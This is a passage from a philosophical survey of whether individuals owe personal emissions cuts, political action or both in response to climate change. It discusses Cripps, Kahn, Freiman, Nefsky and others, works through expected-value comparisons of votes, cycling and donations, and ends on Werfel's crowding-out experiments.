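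Cripps can resist part of this. The example of the straps is persuasive, but it does not test which duty comes first, because a passenger can let go and warn the others at the same time. Suppose the passenger can reach a lever that might free the victim, but only if she holds on to her strap for a few more seconds. If the lever is likely to work, she should hold on and reach for it, even though she is adding to the pressure. Campaigners sometimes face a similar choice, for instance when they have to fly to a summit to protest. More often, they have to decide whether to spend their savings on a heat pump or give them to a campaign.

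Leaving the group is also not enough. If a passenger lets go after an hour, the victim is still choking, partly because of what the passenger did during that hour. In *On climate matters*, an article on the philosopher John Broome, Cripps (2016) pointed out that people who are now old have been emitting all their lives, and that it is already too late to prevent some of the resulting suffering by cutting emissions. Polluters therefore owe more than stopping, and helping to organise a remedy is plausibly part of what they owe. This holds even though the group cannot act, because each member can try to organise the others.

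The article also contains Cripps's best reason for denying that the duty to stop must come first. Broome estimates that a typical person in a rich country emits enough in a lifetime to destroy more than six months of healthy human life, and concludes that everyone has a strict duty of justice to cut their net emissions to zero. Cripps replied that this loss does not fall on any one person. If it fell equally on a billion people, each would lose about a sixtieth of a second. Many emitters together seriously harm each victim, and one emitter slightly harms each of many victims, but neither fact shows that an individual emitter seriously harms anyone. If an individual's emissions are wrong only because of how they combine with other people's, Cripps saw no reason why that person's primary duty must be to refrain rather than to help stop the combined harm.

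Glover's bandits could say much the same, but Cripps does not have to deny that tiny harms add up. She only needs to show that a person may give priority to preventing much more of the same harm, which is plausible when that person's own contribution to anyone's suffering is too small to notice. She limited the argument to such contributions, partly so that it would not permit a campaigner to assassinate the heads of oil companies. The argument therefore does not apply to a company that causes a tenth of the damage, because the company's share alone would perceptibly harm people.

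Where cutting back would not interfere with campaigning, Placani has the better argument. The Sunday driver's trip does not help his campaign, and he could easily stay at home. By Cripps's own conditions, he is among those responsible partly because he could easily have avoided contributing, so it would be odd to say that he has no reason to avoid it unless others are watching. Placani also quotes a version of the condition that would suit Cripps better, which is that the members could together have avoided the harm. But even then, each member's part would have been to emit less.

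Cripps can accept this without giving up her main claim. In the Oxford talk, she denied that people have a duty to minimise their footprint that is both independent of the duty to promote collective action and prior to it. She should concede that there is an independent duty. She came close to doing so in 2020, when she wrote that individual emissions arguably have some moral significance of their own. She can still deny that this duty takes priority when people must choose between cutting their own emissions and doing more to bring about collective action.

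## 2014 to 2024: what restraint is owed while collective action is slow

A campaign for a collective agreement can take decades while the harm continues. At the Durban climate conference in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty by 2015 that would take effect only in 2020. Schwenkenbecher had such delays in mind when she asked whether people in rich countries must cut their emissions while their governments do too little. Someone who knows only that she must work for a treaty still doesn't know how much she may drive during those nine years.

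Johnson eventually answered that she should cut back as far as this helps the campaign, and Cripps, who ranked promoting collective action first, said much the same. Neither gave much weight to the people who would suffer before the campaign succeeded. Kahn, a political theorist at Durham University, came to think that these people are owed some restraint in the meantime.

### Harm with no obvious culprit

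Kahn's theory is about essentially aggregative harm. A harm is aggregative if it results from many separate, uncoordinated acts. It is essentially aggregative if it is also worse than the sum of the wrongful harm attributable to each act.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, extends the idea beyond overgrazing to harms that occur when a total passes a threshold, as when warming reaches a tipping point. She also includes gentrification, where affluent newcomers together price out long-term residents, though no single newcomer or exact number of newcomers does so. Other harms result from a combination of different kinds of acts. The political theorist Iris Marion Young described how zoning decisions, landlords' policies and the choices of businesses and consumers together leave working-class single mothers in American cities vulnerable to homelessness.

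In all these cases, people cause others foreseeable and avoidable harm, yet it may be hard to find anyone who has broken a duty. Kahn considers this a serious defect in a moral code. She looks for duties that would prevent such harms if people generally followed them, while taking into account that some people will not.

### What changes when the duty is negative

Philosophers call a duty not to harm people a negative duty and a duty to help them a positive one. Johnson's duty to promote the common good is positive. In 2014, Kahn added a negative duty to take precautions.

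The herders cannot do other good works instead of fulfilling the negative duty, because it concerns a harm they would contribute to. If Johnson's duty were their only one, a herder could perhaps spend her evenings raising money for a hospital instead, since that also promotes the common good.

The negative basis also means that the fault of a person who does nothing is closer to negligence than to a lack of generosity. Kahn (2018) argues in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* that people who could not reasonably avoid contributing to an injustice are not to blame for doing so, but may be to blame for making no effort to organise against it. Suppose a herder spends the winter calling meetings and the pasture still fails in spring. On this view she is not to blame, even though her sheep grazed there, but a neighbour who could easily have come to the meetings and never did is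 to blame, even though he grazed no more sheep than she did.

Negative duties, or duties not to harm, are usually strict, but Kahn's requires only reasonable precautions. She weighs the burden of a precaution against how serious and likely the harm is and the chance that the precaution will work. A parent with young children may owe less, and it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to organise thoroughly apathetic neighbours. Positive duties have similar limits, so classing Kahn's duty as negative adds less strictness than one might expect.

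Cutting back is also a precaution, but Kahn thought it was a weaker one because it needs almost everyone to join in, while an agreement needs only enough people to set it up and enforce it. The herders would also have to guess how far to cut, since one with a large family might deserve more of the grass and one who could earn a living elsewhere might deserve less.

Kahn did allow for restraint as a fallback. Thomas Pogge and Uwe Steinhoff had suggested to her that only people who take more than their fair share of what the pasture can sustain contribute to its ruin. Kahn wrote that if they are right, herders who fail to get an agreement must cut back to a sustainable level. That would bring back the Kantian answer that Johnson rejected, at least once organising has failed. But she did not say when a herder may conclude that it has failed, and a campaign for a climate treaty can go on for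 decades without clearly failing.

### Steps towards a group that can act

The philosopher Stephanie Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, set out what a duty to organise involves. Unlike Cripps, she held that a group can have duties only if it is organised enough to count as an agent. Like Cripps, she had to explain who must act when no suitable group exists. She argued that individuals can have collectivisation duties, which are duties to take steps towards forming a group able to act. Once the group exists, it has a duty to do what its members could not do alone.

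People do not always need an organisation to act together, so Collins, in *Precis of Group Duties*, treats collectivisation duties as one form of a broader coordination duty, which is a duty to act in response to other people with a view to the outcome. For example, strangers who see a swimmer in trouble might wade out and form a human chain without a leader. But millions of drivers could hardly limit their total emissions that way, so they need a body that can set a limit and enforce it.

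Kahn adopted this account of what organising involves. A person first finds out which institutions exist and how well they work. She may then join a party, put pressure on a government or start a new organisation, and her next step depends on how others respond. She can fulfil the duty even if others refuse to cooperate and her efforts achieve nothing.

Such a duty may be too easy to acquire. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson imagines that you, Kim and Jo could save a drowning swimmer, but only together. Kim and Jo would refuse to help whatever you did, though you can't know this. According to Björnsson, Collins's theory implies that you must at least signal that you are willing to help, because the duty depends on what the three of you could do. He finds this implausible, since if you later learned that they would have refused anyway, it would be odd to regret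 not having signalled.

His objection concerns what you ought to do given all the facts, including those you cannot know. Given only what you know, you should obviously shout to Kim and Jo. Campaigners are usually in that position, because they cannot tell in advance who will refuse. The objection is stronger for someone who has asked many times and learned that the answer will always be no. She may no longer have a duty to ask, but she still has to decide how much to contribute to the harm herself.

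Collins assigns these duties to people who are able to help, while Kahn originally assigned them to people who would otherwise contribute to the harm. In the 2023 paper, Kahn leaves open whether the duties belong to contributors, those able to help, those who benefit or everyone. If everyone has them equally, the herders lose the special tie to their pasture that the negative duty gave them.

### Restraint as a stopgap

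Kahn now holds that people have two duties. They must work to create and maintain governing bodies that prevent essentially aggregative harms reliably, fairly and efficiently. If a serious harm is imminent and those bodies would come too late to prevent it, people must also refrain from acts of a kind likely to help cause it.

She chose this duty of restraint by comparing it with alternatives and asking which of them people could reasonably reject. One alternative is to ban every act of a kind that sometimes adds up to harm. This would be safe but too restrictive, since no affluent person could ever move to a working-class neighbourhood. Another, which she takes from Parfit, is to require restraint only from the smallest group that could prevent the harm by holding back.

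Kahn tests Parfit's principle on a lake. Twenty people release chemical A into it, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. The smallest group that could prevent the deaths is the twenty who release A, so the principle requires only them to stop. Kahn objects that if even one of the twenty disobeyed, the six would still die. She also thinks it unfair to put the whole burden on these twenty, who have done the same as the other seventy.

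Her own principle, adapted from a test by the philosopher Julia Nefsky, applies to all ninety. Under it, people should hold back if their acts are of a kind that could help cause the harm, it is still "up in the air" whether the harm will occur, and restraint could help prevent it.

To see how much safer this is, suppose each person who is asked to hold back has an independent 95% chance of doing so. If only the twenty are asked, the chance that they all comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all ninety are asked, the lake is safe as long as at least one chemical is missing entirely. The probability of that is

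1 − (1 − 0.95²⁰)(1 − 0.95³⁰)(1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 56%.

So the broader duty does better, but even with very obedient people the gas still forms 44% of the time. An authority could improve on both principles by banning chemical A, inspecting the twenty sites where people release it, and taxing the other seventy people to compensate those who had to stop. Kahn prefers governing bodies in the long run largely because they can enforce rules and share burdens in ways that a simple moral norm cannot.

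The duty of restraint allows exceptions. For example, drivers might have to keep petrol and diesel cars out of a city centre to protect people with asthma, but disabled drivers who need their cars could still use them. The duty ends once governing bodies protect people adequately. After that, people must obey the rules and check that the authorities are doing their job.

Kahn's method has a gap because it compares principles on the assumption that most people, though not all, will follow them. Before there is an agreement, most people may not even recognise a duty of restraint. A principle that would work well if most people followed it may then require a pointless sacrifice from the few who do.

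### Smog and fish

How much this matters depends on whether restraint by a few does any good. Imagine a town in a valley where still winter air traps exhaust fumes. Twenty thousand people drive in each day, and the council cannot ban cars until spring. Suppose every thousand fewer cars a day keeps one person with asthma out of hospital each week. If four thousand drivers take the bus instead, four people a week avoid hospital, even though the other sixteen thousand keep driving.

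Kahn's duty gives the right answer in this town. The harm is serious and close, the ban will come too late for this winter, and the amount of harm is not yet settled. A driver who could easily take the bus should do so without waiting for the council to tell her, whether or not most others will. Campaigning for the ban does not excuse her from this.

In a hypothetical bay, ten boats each land 10 tonnes of fish a season. The stock will collapse if the total catch exceeds 60 tonnes, and legal quotas are two years away. Buyers will take 100 tonnes, and any boat can land up to 15. If three boats stay in port, the other seven still land 100 tonnes. If five stay, the rest land 75 tonnes and the stock still collapses. It survives only if at least six stay.

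Suppose one owner is sure that no more than two others will hold back. The collapse is inevitable, so Kahn's principle permits her to fish. But if she thinks there is a small chance that five others will hold back, the outcome is not yet settled and she has a duty to stay in port. She will probably lose a season's income while her rivals catch the fish she leaves. Kahn accepts that people can owe restraint that makes no difference by itself, and she would let a strong enough need override it. Even so, a slight doubt about the other owners should not have such a large effect on what this owner must do. It would be better to weigh the chance of success against the sacrifice, as Kahn did for precautions in 2014.

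The owner also has a better option than staying in port and hoping, which is to tell the other nine that she will stay in port if at least five of them do. She loses very little if they refuse, and if they accept, they have the beginnings of an agreement. So people should restrain themselves without waiting for others when restraint by a few reduces the harm, and otherwise they should first offer to restrain themselves if enough others do.

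Climate change is more like the smog than the fish, since other people's responses usually cancel only part of a driver's cut in emissions. It is harder to say whether the harm is imminent. Much of it is decades away, but the emissions that will cause it are hard to undo. Imminence should therefore depend on how soon it will be too late to prevent the harm, not how soon people will suffer it. By that measure, the duty of restraint already applies to avoidable emissions.

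### Cutting back or doing nothing

In 2014, Schwenkenbecher reached a similar conclusion about emissions without Kahn's two-part theory. She argued that Paula's drive to work can be wrong, and she had to answer the objections that cycling instead has no effect and that such duties are too demanding.

On the first complaint, she conceded that it is hard to require people to contribute to a joint effort when they do not know whether enough others will join. She relied more on people's influence on one another. A settled habit of cycling might persuade others, even though a single ride probably would not. By her figures, Paula's car commute emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the habit also avoids far more emissions than any one ride. On the second, she pointed out that many ways to cut household emissions cost little or nothing, and some save money in the long run.

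She also rejected Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison with a dangerous bridge that only the government has a duty to repair. She argued that if a government fails to act on climate change, others who can take on part of its task should do so, including by pressing the government to act.

Schwenkenbecher thought people should divide their efforts according to what Young called collective ability, the relative ease with which they can organise others. Those who have a lot of it may have to concentrate on organising, even if that means doing less to cut their own emissions. Those who have less should cut their emissions in the meantime. For most people, she wrote, the real choice is between cutting back and doing nothing.

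She gave no evidence for that last claim, and it seems too pessimistic. Writing to a politician takes less effort than cycling to work for a month. A person's unwillingness to campaign also doesn't release her from a duty to do it. Schwenkenbecher is more convincing when she says that people rarely have to choose between campaigning and personal restraint. Turning down the heating takes no time away from a campaign, so most people can do both.

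Her allowance for good organisers is reasonable for household emissions, which are small compared with what a successful campaign could save. It would be too generous to someone who has influence but also causes a large share of the harm. The owner of a coal-fired power station may easily get a meeting with a minister, but closing the station would also spare many people from harm, and he can lobby for stricter rules without keeping it open.

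## 2013 to 2026: whether one person's political effort makes any more difference

Someone who can both campaign and cut back does not have to rank the two, but Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong put politics first, on the grounds that one person's restraint achieves nothing. One person's vote, letter or place in a march usually achieves nothing either. If futility removes the duty to drive less, it seems to remove the duty to press for new laws as well.

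*Is It All For Nothing?*, by the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2023), develops this parity objection in detail. Freiman argues that anyone who rejects the duty to cut emissions on grounds of futility must also reject the political duty. He leaves open whether futility does cancel the duty to cut emissions.

### The parity objection

Freiman puts an American's chance of casting the decisive vote in a presidential election at about one in 60 million. The chance is better in a local election, but local governments can do little about a global problem. Likewise, a protest march may change a government's mind, but it would almost always have done so with one fewer marcher. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, makes the same point about signing a petition.

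Freiman then takes the principles that Sinnott-Armstrong tested on the Sunday drive and applies them to a bad vote. His example is Tobias, who votes for the candidate with the funniest jokes even though he knows her environmental policy is harmful. The election would have had the same result without his vote, so Tobias harms nobody by Sinnott-Armstrong's standard. He is also unlikely to influence other voters, who usually don't know how he voted. His maxim passes the universal-law test as easily as the driver's does.

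Freiman argues that voting is not a special case, because an informed vote takes hours or days, not just the few minutes needed to cast a ballot. The voter has to learn what the candidates propose, judge whether it would work, and correct for her own political bias. He cites a 2009 poll in which more Americans connected "cap and trade", a system of tradable emissions permits, with regulating Wall Street than with limiting pollution.

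Fairness does not support the political duty over the personal one either. If people who benefit from good government owe an informed vote in return, then people who benefit from others' emissions cuts owe some cuts of their own. Fairness might not require those cuts when too few people are making them, but Freiman thinks too few are working for good climate policy as well.

In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson tries to show that people can have a duty to work for a collective solution without having a duty to abstain personally. Budolfson imagines a stampede that is killing more and more people. Anyone who stops running will be trampled to death. Each runner holds a button, and if more than half of them press their buttons, a harmless device will put everyone to sleep and end the stampede. Each runner should press the button and keep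 running. Budolfson thinks that people should likewise support good climate policy while they go on emitting.

Freiman objects that Budolfson does not say how likely one press is to stop the stampede, and that pressing a button takes only a second. He doubts that anyone would have to spend a whole Saturday pressing it for a one in 60 million chance of success. Whether someone would have to depends on how many lives are at stake. If the stampede were going to kill 600 million people, the Saturday would save an expected ten lives, and most people would think it well spent. No real stampede would kill that many people, but some national policies affect hundreds of millions.

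The parity objection is more damaging to Sinnott-Armstrong than to Johnson, who could reply that nobody can undo an organiser's work just by grazing more sheep. That reply shows that organising is not self-defeating, but it leaves open whether one more organiser has any significant effect.

### What a vote is worth

Parfit's expected-value calculation for a vote also works in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose, using invented figures, that a climate policy would save 100 million tonnes. One party has a 50% chance of enacting it if it wins, and the other party never would. For a voter with a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected saving is

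100 million × 0.5 ÷ 10 million = 5 tonnes.

The effect of political effort can be compared with that of private restraint. In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, the philosopher Avram Hiller puts the emissions from a 25-mile Sunday drive at 14.1 kilograms. Cycling to work instead of driving saves about two tonnes a year, on Schwenkenbecher's figures.

| Chance of deciding the election | Expected saving from one vote | In 25-mile drives | In time spent cycling to work |
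|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 5 tonnes | 355 | 2½ years |
| 1 in 60 million | 830 kg | 59 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 50 kg | 3½ | 9 days |

One vote can be worth more than two years of cycling in a close race, but it may be worth less than skipping four drives where one party is nearly certain to win.

These figures are based on assumptions that favour voting: that the other party would not enact the policy, that no later government would repeal it, and that the voter picks the better party. If the other party also has a 20% chance of enacting the policy, the election result changes the odds by only 30 percentage points, and the top figure falls from 5 tonnes to 3. A voter who identifies the better party three times out of four gains 5 tonnes when she is right and loses 5 when she is wrong, for an average gain of 2.5. If she is only guessing, the average gain is zero. Freiman's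 point about information is therefore important, but it concerns whether a voter knows which result would be better, and it would apply even if she could choose the government by herself.

The figure for cycling also needs correcting, because other drivers may buy some of the fuel the cyclist doesn't use. If this offsets half of her cut, a year of cycling saves one tonne rather than two.

To convert emissions into harm, Hiller starts from philosopher John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions will cause the death or severe suffering of one or two people. Hiller calculates that each kilogram causes about 0.43 person-hours of serious harm. The drive therefore causes about six hours of it, which he compares to ruining somebody's afternoon. At that rate, a vote worth 5 tonnes prevents 2,150 person-hours of harm, or about 90 days.

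Hiller divides total harm by total emissions to get his rate, although what matters is the extra harm from one more drive. He argues that this average is a reasonable estimate of the extra harm as long as nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are.

### Voting green because it is cheap

Aaron Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, thinks this kind of calculation assumes what it is meant to prove. He illustrates the method with invented numbers. Suppose every 50,000 high emitters together push the climate past another threshold, and each threshold kills 100,000 people. Each emitter then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering a threshold, and so is responsible for two expected deaths. But a high emitter's lifetime emissions warm the planet by roughly a billionth of a degree, and Maltais sees no evidence that such a small change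 could trigger anything. It might only bring the same damage forward by a moment.

Hiller answers the point about timing by arguing that faster warming gives people and other species less time to adapt, and that feedbacks in the carbon cycle can make early emissions worse than late ones. But this argument is about warming as a whole and doesn't measure the effect of one person's billionth of a degree.

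Maltais therefore defended a duty to vote green on other grounds. He first considered fairness. According to the studies he cited, humanity could emit about a trillion tonnes of carbon in total and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. It had already emitted half of that. Someone who emits freely before there are rules leaves less of this budget for everyone else, so it may be unfair to wait for the rules before cutting back. But Maltais thought this argument worked only if governments were reasonably likely to enforce a budget, and he did not think they were.

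He concluded that because success is so unlikely, morality can require only actions that demand little of people. Voting for the party with the best climate policy qualifies, but investing heavily in campaigning does not. His best point is that a green voter may be voting for expensive petrol, but she pays for it only if enough others vote the same way, and then everyone has to pay. Her vote is like the boat owner's offer to stay in port if enough of the others do.

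Maltais accepted that people must also cut their emissions when doing so requires little or no sacrifice. He distinguished acts that require little sacrifice from those that require a lot, whether political or private, so his argument does not give politics priority over restraint.

The small sacrifice involved in voting also can't fully explain a duty to vote green. Freiman points out that nobody has a duty to throw coins into a well and wish for a stable climate, though that takes less effort than voting. The vote must also do some good, and Maltais said that it does, in an extremely small way. But if a small effect is enough to justify a small sacrifice, a larger effect should justify a larger one. An evening spent canvassing in a close race might bring in twenty votes, so a person who has a duty to vote may well have a duty to canvass too. Maltais partly allowed for this when he wrote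 that people who can influence policy have special responsibilities.

### Budolfson's doubts

Budolfson's objection to adding up small effects is more general. In one of his examples, an asteroid is about to destroy the earth. Everyone could prevent this by going to Kansas and firing ray guns at the asteroid together, but nearly everyone will stay home. Each person who goes will delay the end by a thousandth of a second. Budolfson thinks it would be absurd to require anyone to spend a week of their remaining time on the trip.

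The example is a stronger objection to expected-value reasoning than it first appears, because anyone who simply adds up benefits has to recommend the trip. A thousandth of a second for each of eight billion people comes to eight million seconds, or about 93 days of human life, in exchange for one traveller's week.

In *On individual and shared obligations*, Björnsson argues that such amounts add up, using an argument modelled on one by the philosopher Zach Barnett. He imagines ten billion people ranked by how well the rest of their lives will probably go. Everyone then moves down one place, except the person at the bottom, who moves to the top. The new world contains the same set of prospects as the old one, so there seems to be no reason to prefer either. Yet the person who was at the bottom has gained enormously, and only a great number of losses, each too small to matter by itself, can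 balance that gain, so those losses must add up.

This is a strong argument that tiny losses matter, but it does not show that a person must give up a week to prevent them. Many people will still agree with Budolfson about Kansas.

A vote is different because it offers a small chance of a large benefit rather than a certain but imperceptible benefit to each of billions of people. Budolfson accepts that a vote has some chance of tipping an election. His argument that someone else's emissions would cross any threshold a moment later doesn't apply to votes, because the polls close at a fixed time and nobody can supply a missing vote afterwards.

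Nefsky thinks a drive could make a difference despite the argument about timing only if global emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, which is possible but very unlikely. John Broome has argued that even a tiny delay can alter the weather, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nefsky replies that the change is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. She may overstate how unlikely it is that emissions would peak at a threshold, since there may be many thresholds and the final total has to fall somewhere among them. Still, nobody can estimate the chance that a drive will make a difference, whereas forecasters can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results.

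Freiman turns another of Budolfson's arguments against voting. Budolfson argues that reasoning from tiny risks leads to absurd conclusions. He claims that a person's emissions are about as likely to cause a catastrophe as swimming in the sea or boiling water for tea, and nobody thinks making tea is wrong. Freiman infers that people may ignore very small risks for the sake of a noticeable benefit. He argues that a family may go to the beach instead of studying the candidates, just as a pilot may fly a helicopter for fun although it might crash into a school.

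But expected-value reasoning forbids an act only when the risk multiplied by the harm is greater than the benefit. It does not forbid tea, and a carefully maintained helicopter probably passes the test too. The family's weekend might also pass if they live where one party always wins, but it might not if they live in the most marginal constituency in the country. A rule that ignores all very small chances would treat both cases the same. The comparison with swimming is also weak, because a swimmer raises the sea only until he gets out, while a driver's carbon dioxide stays in the air.

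Budolfson can therefore treat voting and driving differently if he relies on timing, but not if he relies on the smallness of the risk.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own answer, in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), is that an act can help to bring something about even if it has no chance of making a difference to whether it happens. She thinks ordinary voters already see it this way. Someone who voted for Hillary Clinton to keep Donald Trump out of the White House probably thought that her vote did something towards that goal, without imagining that Clinton would win by a single vote.

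Nefsky (2017) proposed a test for whether an act can help to bring about an outcome. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams 2024) discusses it at length. An act can help if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act in that way. For example, a vote can help a candidate who might lose for lack of votes, but not one who already has more than enough.

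A later example of Nefsky's shows what the test excludes. Three people meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One has a $5 note, one has a $10 note and the third has a quarter. The two notes buy three bars, and adding the quarter makes no difference, because $15.25 also buys three. The owner of the quarter therefore has little or no reason to put it in. If she had a whole dollar instead, the total would be $16, enough for a fourth bar.

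Private restraint meets Nefsky's test as easily as voting does. Severe warming might still happen partly because too few people cut back on driving, so cutting back can help to prevent it.

It is hard to say how strong a reason this provides. In an evenly matched election, a vote has a 50% chance of helping in Nefsky's sense, whether a thousand people vote or a hundred million. Nefsky is sympathetic to the idea that the reason grows stronger with the importance of the outcome, the size of the act's part in it, and how open the result still is. Nye and colleagues argue that the size of the act's part must mean how much the act raises the chance of success.

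They give an example with two poisoned people. One needs a single dart of antidote to survive, the other needs two, and rescuers have already fired one dart at each. Anyone with a third dart should obviously fire it at the person who needs two. It would be only half of that person's dose and the whole of the other's, but the other person has already had enough to survive. If this is right, the account of helping leads to much the same conclusions as expected value about where to put one's effort.

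Björnsson doubts that being able to help, in Nefsky's sense, always gives someone a reason to do so. In his example, two people are struggling to save a drowning man from rough water, and Björnsson could join them but is too weak and inexperienced to improve their chances. The rescue might still fail because too few people joined in, so he could help by Nefsky's test. Yet trying seems pointless, and if he could instead make the last few metres slightly easier for another swimmer who is about to reach the shore safely, he should do that. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* also questions whether helping in Nefsky's sense gives people any reason to act.

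Björnsson's example is persuasive because he knows that his effort would not improve the odds at all. Voters and drivers seldom know this about their own efforts. But if their reason to act is that they might improve the odds, Nefsky's account no longer avoids relying on small chances.

Nefsky's work is more useful on what kind of duty people have. She compares Ms Lavish, who flies constantly and takes her SUV out every Sunday for fun, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny flat, rarely flies, and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One of Green's trips may produce the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's. Judged by expected value, either both trips are then wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks Lavish is doing something wrong and Green is not, and that the same problem affects theories about complicity in collective harm.

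Her solution is an imperfect duty to keep one's emissions low enough over time. Under this duty, a single Sunday drive need not be wrong, as Sinnott-Armstrong said, but it is wrong to live like Lavish. A supporter of expected value could get a similar result by limiting how much anyone has to sacrifice in total, since Green may have reached the limit and Lavish clearly has not.

Nefsky writes that her discussion applies to activism too. Missing one march is not wrong, but never doing anything political may be. If Nefsky is right, the duty to cut back can be as flexible as Johnson's duty to organise, and its vagueness is no reason to rank it lower.

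### The activist's perspective

Björnsson defends a way of thinking that he believes most activists share. On this view, people together can largely solve a problem such as climate change, so they have a collective obligation to solve it, and each of them therefore has some obligation to help, at least when success is likely enough. Collins had denied that an unorganised group can have obligations, and the objection that one person's effort makes no difference applies to each member of such a group.

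Björnsson answers the point about groups with an account of shared obligation, on which a group ought to do something important if it would do it were all its members to care as much as morality can demand. In his example, some teenagers have chased a cat up a tree, and it takes at least two of them to put up a ladder. If they all cared properly about the cat, they would get it down, so together they ought to. A teenager whose friends refuse to help has no obligation to get it down alone, because she can't, but she still shares the group's obligation.

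Properly caring people would solve the climate problem only if caring gave each of them a reason to do something about it. To show that it would, Björnsson relies mainly on expected value. He first answers Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that the harm of climate change is emergent, using the example of a town where about 200 people carry a gene that gives them a 50% risk of fatal lung cancer. Exposing the town to a chemical would raise their risk to 52%, which means four more expected deaths. This would be wrong even though nobody could say afterwards that any particular victim would have lived without the exposure. A person can therefore have a duty to reduce expected harm even if nobody can ever trace a particular harm to her.

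Björnsson also explains how someone can work sensibly towards a goal that no single act will achieve. Many goals are a matter of degree. A campaigner who wants a decisive victory gets closer to it with every vote she wins, although no one vote makes a victory decisive. Greatly reducing the threat from climate change is also a matter of degree, and a person can compare her options by how much each one reduces the threat and what she must give up for it. She can also help by making the solution faster, cheaper or fairer, even if she does not make it more likely.

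Björnsson claims only that the activist's perspective is coherent and sensible, and he does not defend the estimates of harm it depends on. His argument also gives no reason to prioritize political action, because he uses the same justification for contributions such as voting for climate legislation, choosing a cleaner energy company, flying less and paying to offset one's emissions.

### Comparing effects with costs

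Defenders of political work can appeal to expected value, helping or the activist's perspective to rebut the charge that it is futile, but the same arguments also apply to private restraint. Anyone who wants to put politics first therefore has to show that it does more good for the same sacrifice.

Nye and colleagues think philosophers have spent too much time asking whether people should contribute to collective efforts at all and too little asking which ones. They compare volunteering for a candidate in a tight race with spending the same evenings criticising her opponent's supporters on social media. Both are political, but arguing online is unlikely to achieve anything. In another example, the better candidate for governor has a large lead and plenty of helpers, while several local races are close and short of volunteers. A volunteer will do more good in one of the local races, even though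 winning the governorship would do more good than winning any one of them.

Suppose that a careful vote in the invented election takes ten hours, and that cycling to work adds 40 minutes a day for 200 days a year, or about 133 hours. If the vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, it saves 500 kilograms an hour, while cycling saves 15. If the chance is one in a billion, the vote saves 5 kilograms an hour, a third as much as cycling. The two are equal when the chance is about one in 330 million.

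Some personal restraint, such as turning down the heating, takes no time and is worth doing before any vote. A ranking of actions by what they achieve for the effort therefore mixes personal restraint with political action. For many people, the easiest household cuts would come first, then voting and campaigning in close races, and last difficult lifestyle changes and hopeless campaigns.

Donations fit into the same ranking. If a group spends $10 million lobbying for the policy and raises its chance of passing by one percentage point, it saves an expected million tonnes at $10 a tonne. A $100 gift would then save 10 tonnes, the same as five years of cycling. This assumes that the policy would not have gained that point without the lobbying, and that the last $100 does as much good as the average $100. Freiman's warning about marches applies here, since a group that already has all the money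 it can use may achieve nothing more with another gift.

If the comparison is only about doing good, it may also favour causes other than climate change. The blog post *Universalizability Done Right* draws on Broome's view that the best charities do far more good per dollar than even cheap carbon offsets. It suggests that, if he is right, giving ten cents to a top charity may do people more good than cutting one's emissions by a tonne. At that rate, the 5-tonne vote would be worth a 50-cent donation.

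That figure is very hard to reconcile with Hiller's. He estimates that a tonne does 430 person-hours of harm, about 18 days of somebody's life. To do more good than that with ten cents, a charity would have to save a whole life of 25,000 days for less than about $140, and even the best charities need far more. Estimates of the harm from a tonne are evidently too uncertain to support exact comparisons between climate action and other causes. Comparing a vote with a drive is safer, because both are measured in tonnes, so the harm per tonne largely cancels out.

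Hiller agrees that giving to famine relief does much more good than cutting emissions, and he thinks people who judge acts only by their results should act accordingly. But he argues that most other moral theories become very strict about emissions, because the driver helps cause the harm rather than merely failing to prevent it. On those theories, casting a well-informed vote doesn't make up for harming someone, for example by leaving a passenger stranded for an afternoon.

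## 2016 to 2026: experiments on private action and support for policy

Comparing a vote with a year of cycling leaves out any effect one has on the other. Johnson feared that private restraint would replace organising, while Hourdequin hoped that such restraint would draw others into a common effort. Researchers have since tested both ideas, mostly in online surveys about climate policy.

### Counting one's good deeds

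After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan began a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, used it to look for crowding out, in which people support a policy less because they have taken, or been offered, a private remedy. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) describes his survey experiments with more than 14,000 people. The main surveys all asked about a higher tax on carbon emissions, and half also contained a checklist on which people ticked the energy-saving actions they had taken. People who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Stanford University's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017).

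Werfel argued that the checklist made people feel they had done enough. Those who filled it in gave more weight to individual action than to government action, and considered energy and the environment less important national priorities. A checklist with a single very easy action made no difference, as we would expect if this were right. The explanation fits less well with the finding that people were 15% less likely to support the tax if they ticked a box saying that recycling was important, since holding that opinion doesn't mean they had done anything. That effect was largest among people who said they cared most about the environment.

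Werfel randomly assigned people to be reminded of their energy saving, but did not assign anyone to save energy. Both halves of the sample had presumably saved about the same amount of electricity, so the result concerns the effect of asking people to list their good deeds just before asking them to pay. He also sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned furthest against government action. But nobody had assigned them to save more energy, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Werfel warned against applying his findings to people who devote their lives to the environment and campaign for government action, who are much like the people Johnson and Hourdequin were arguing about.

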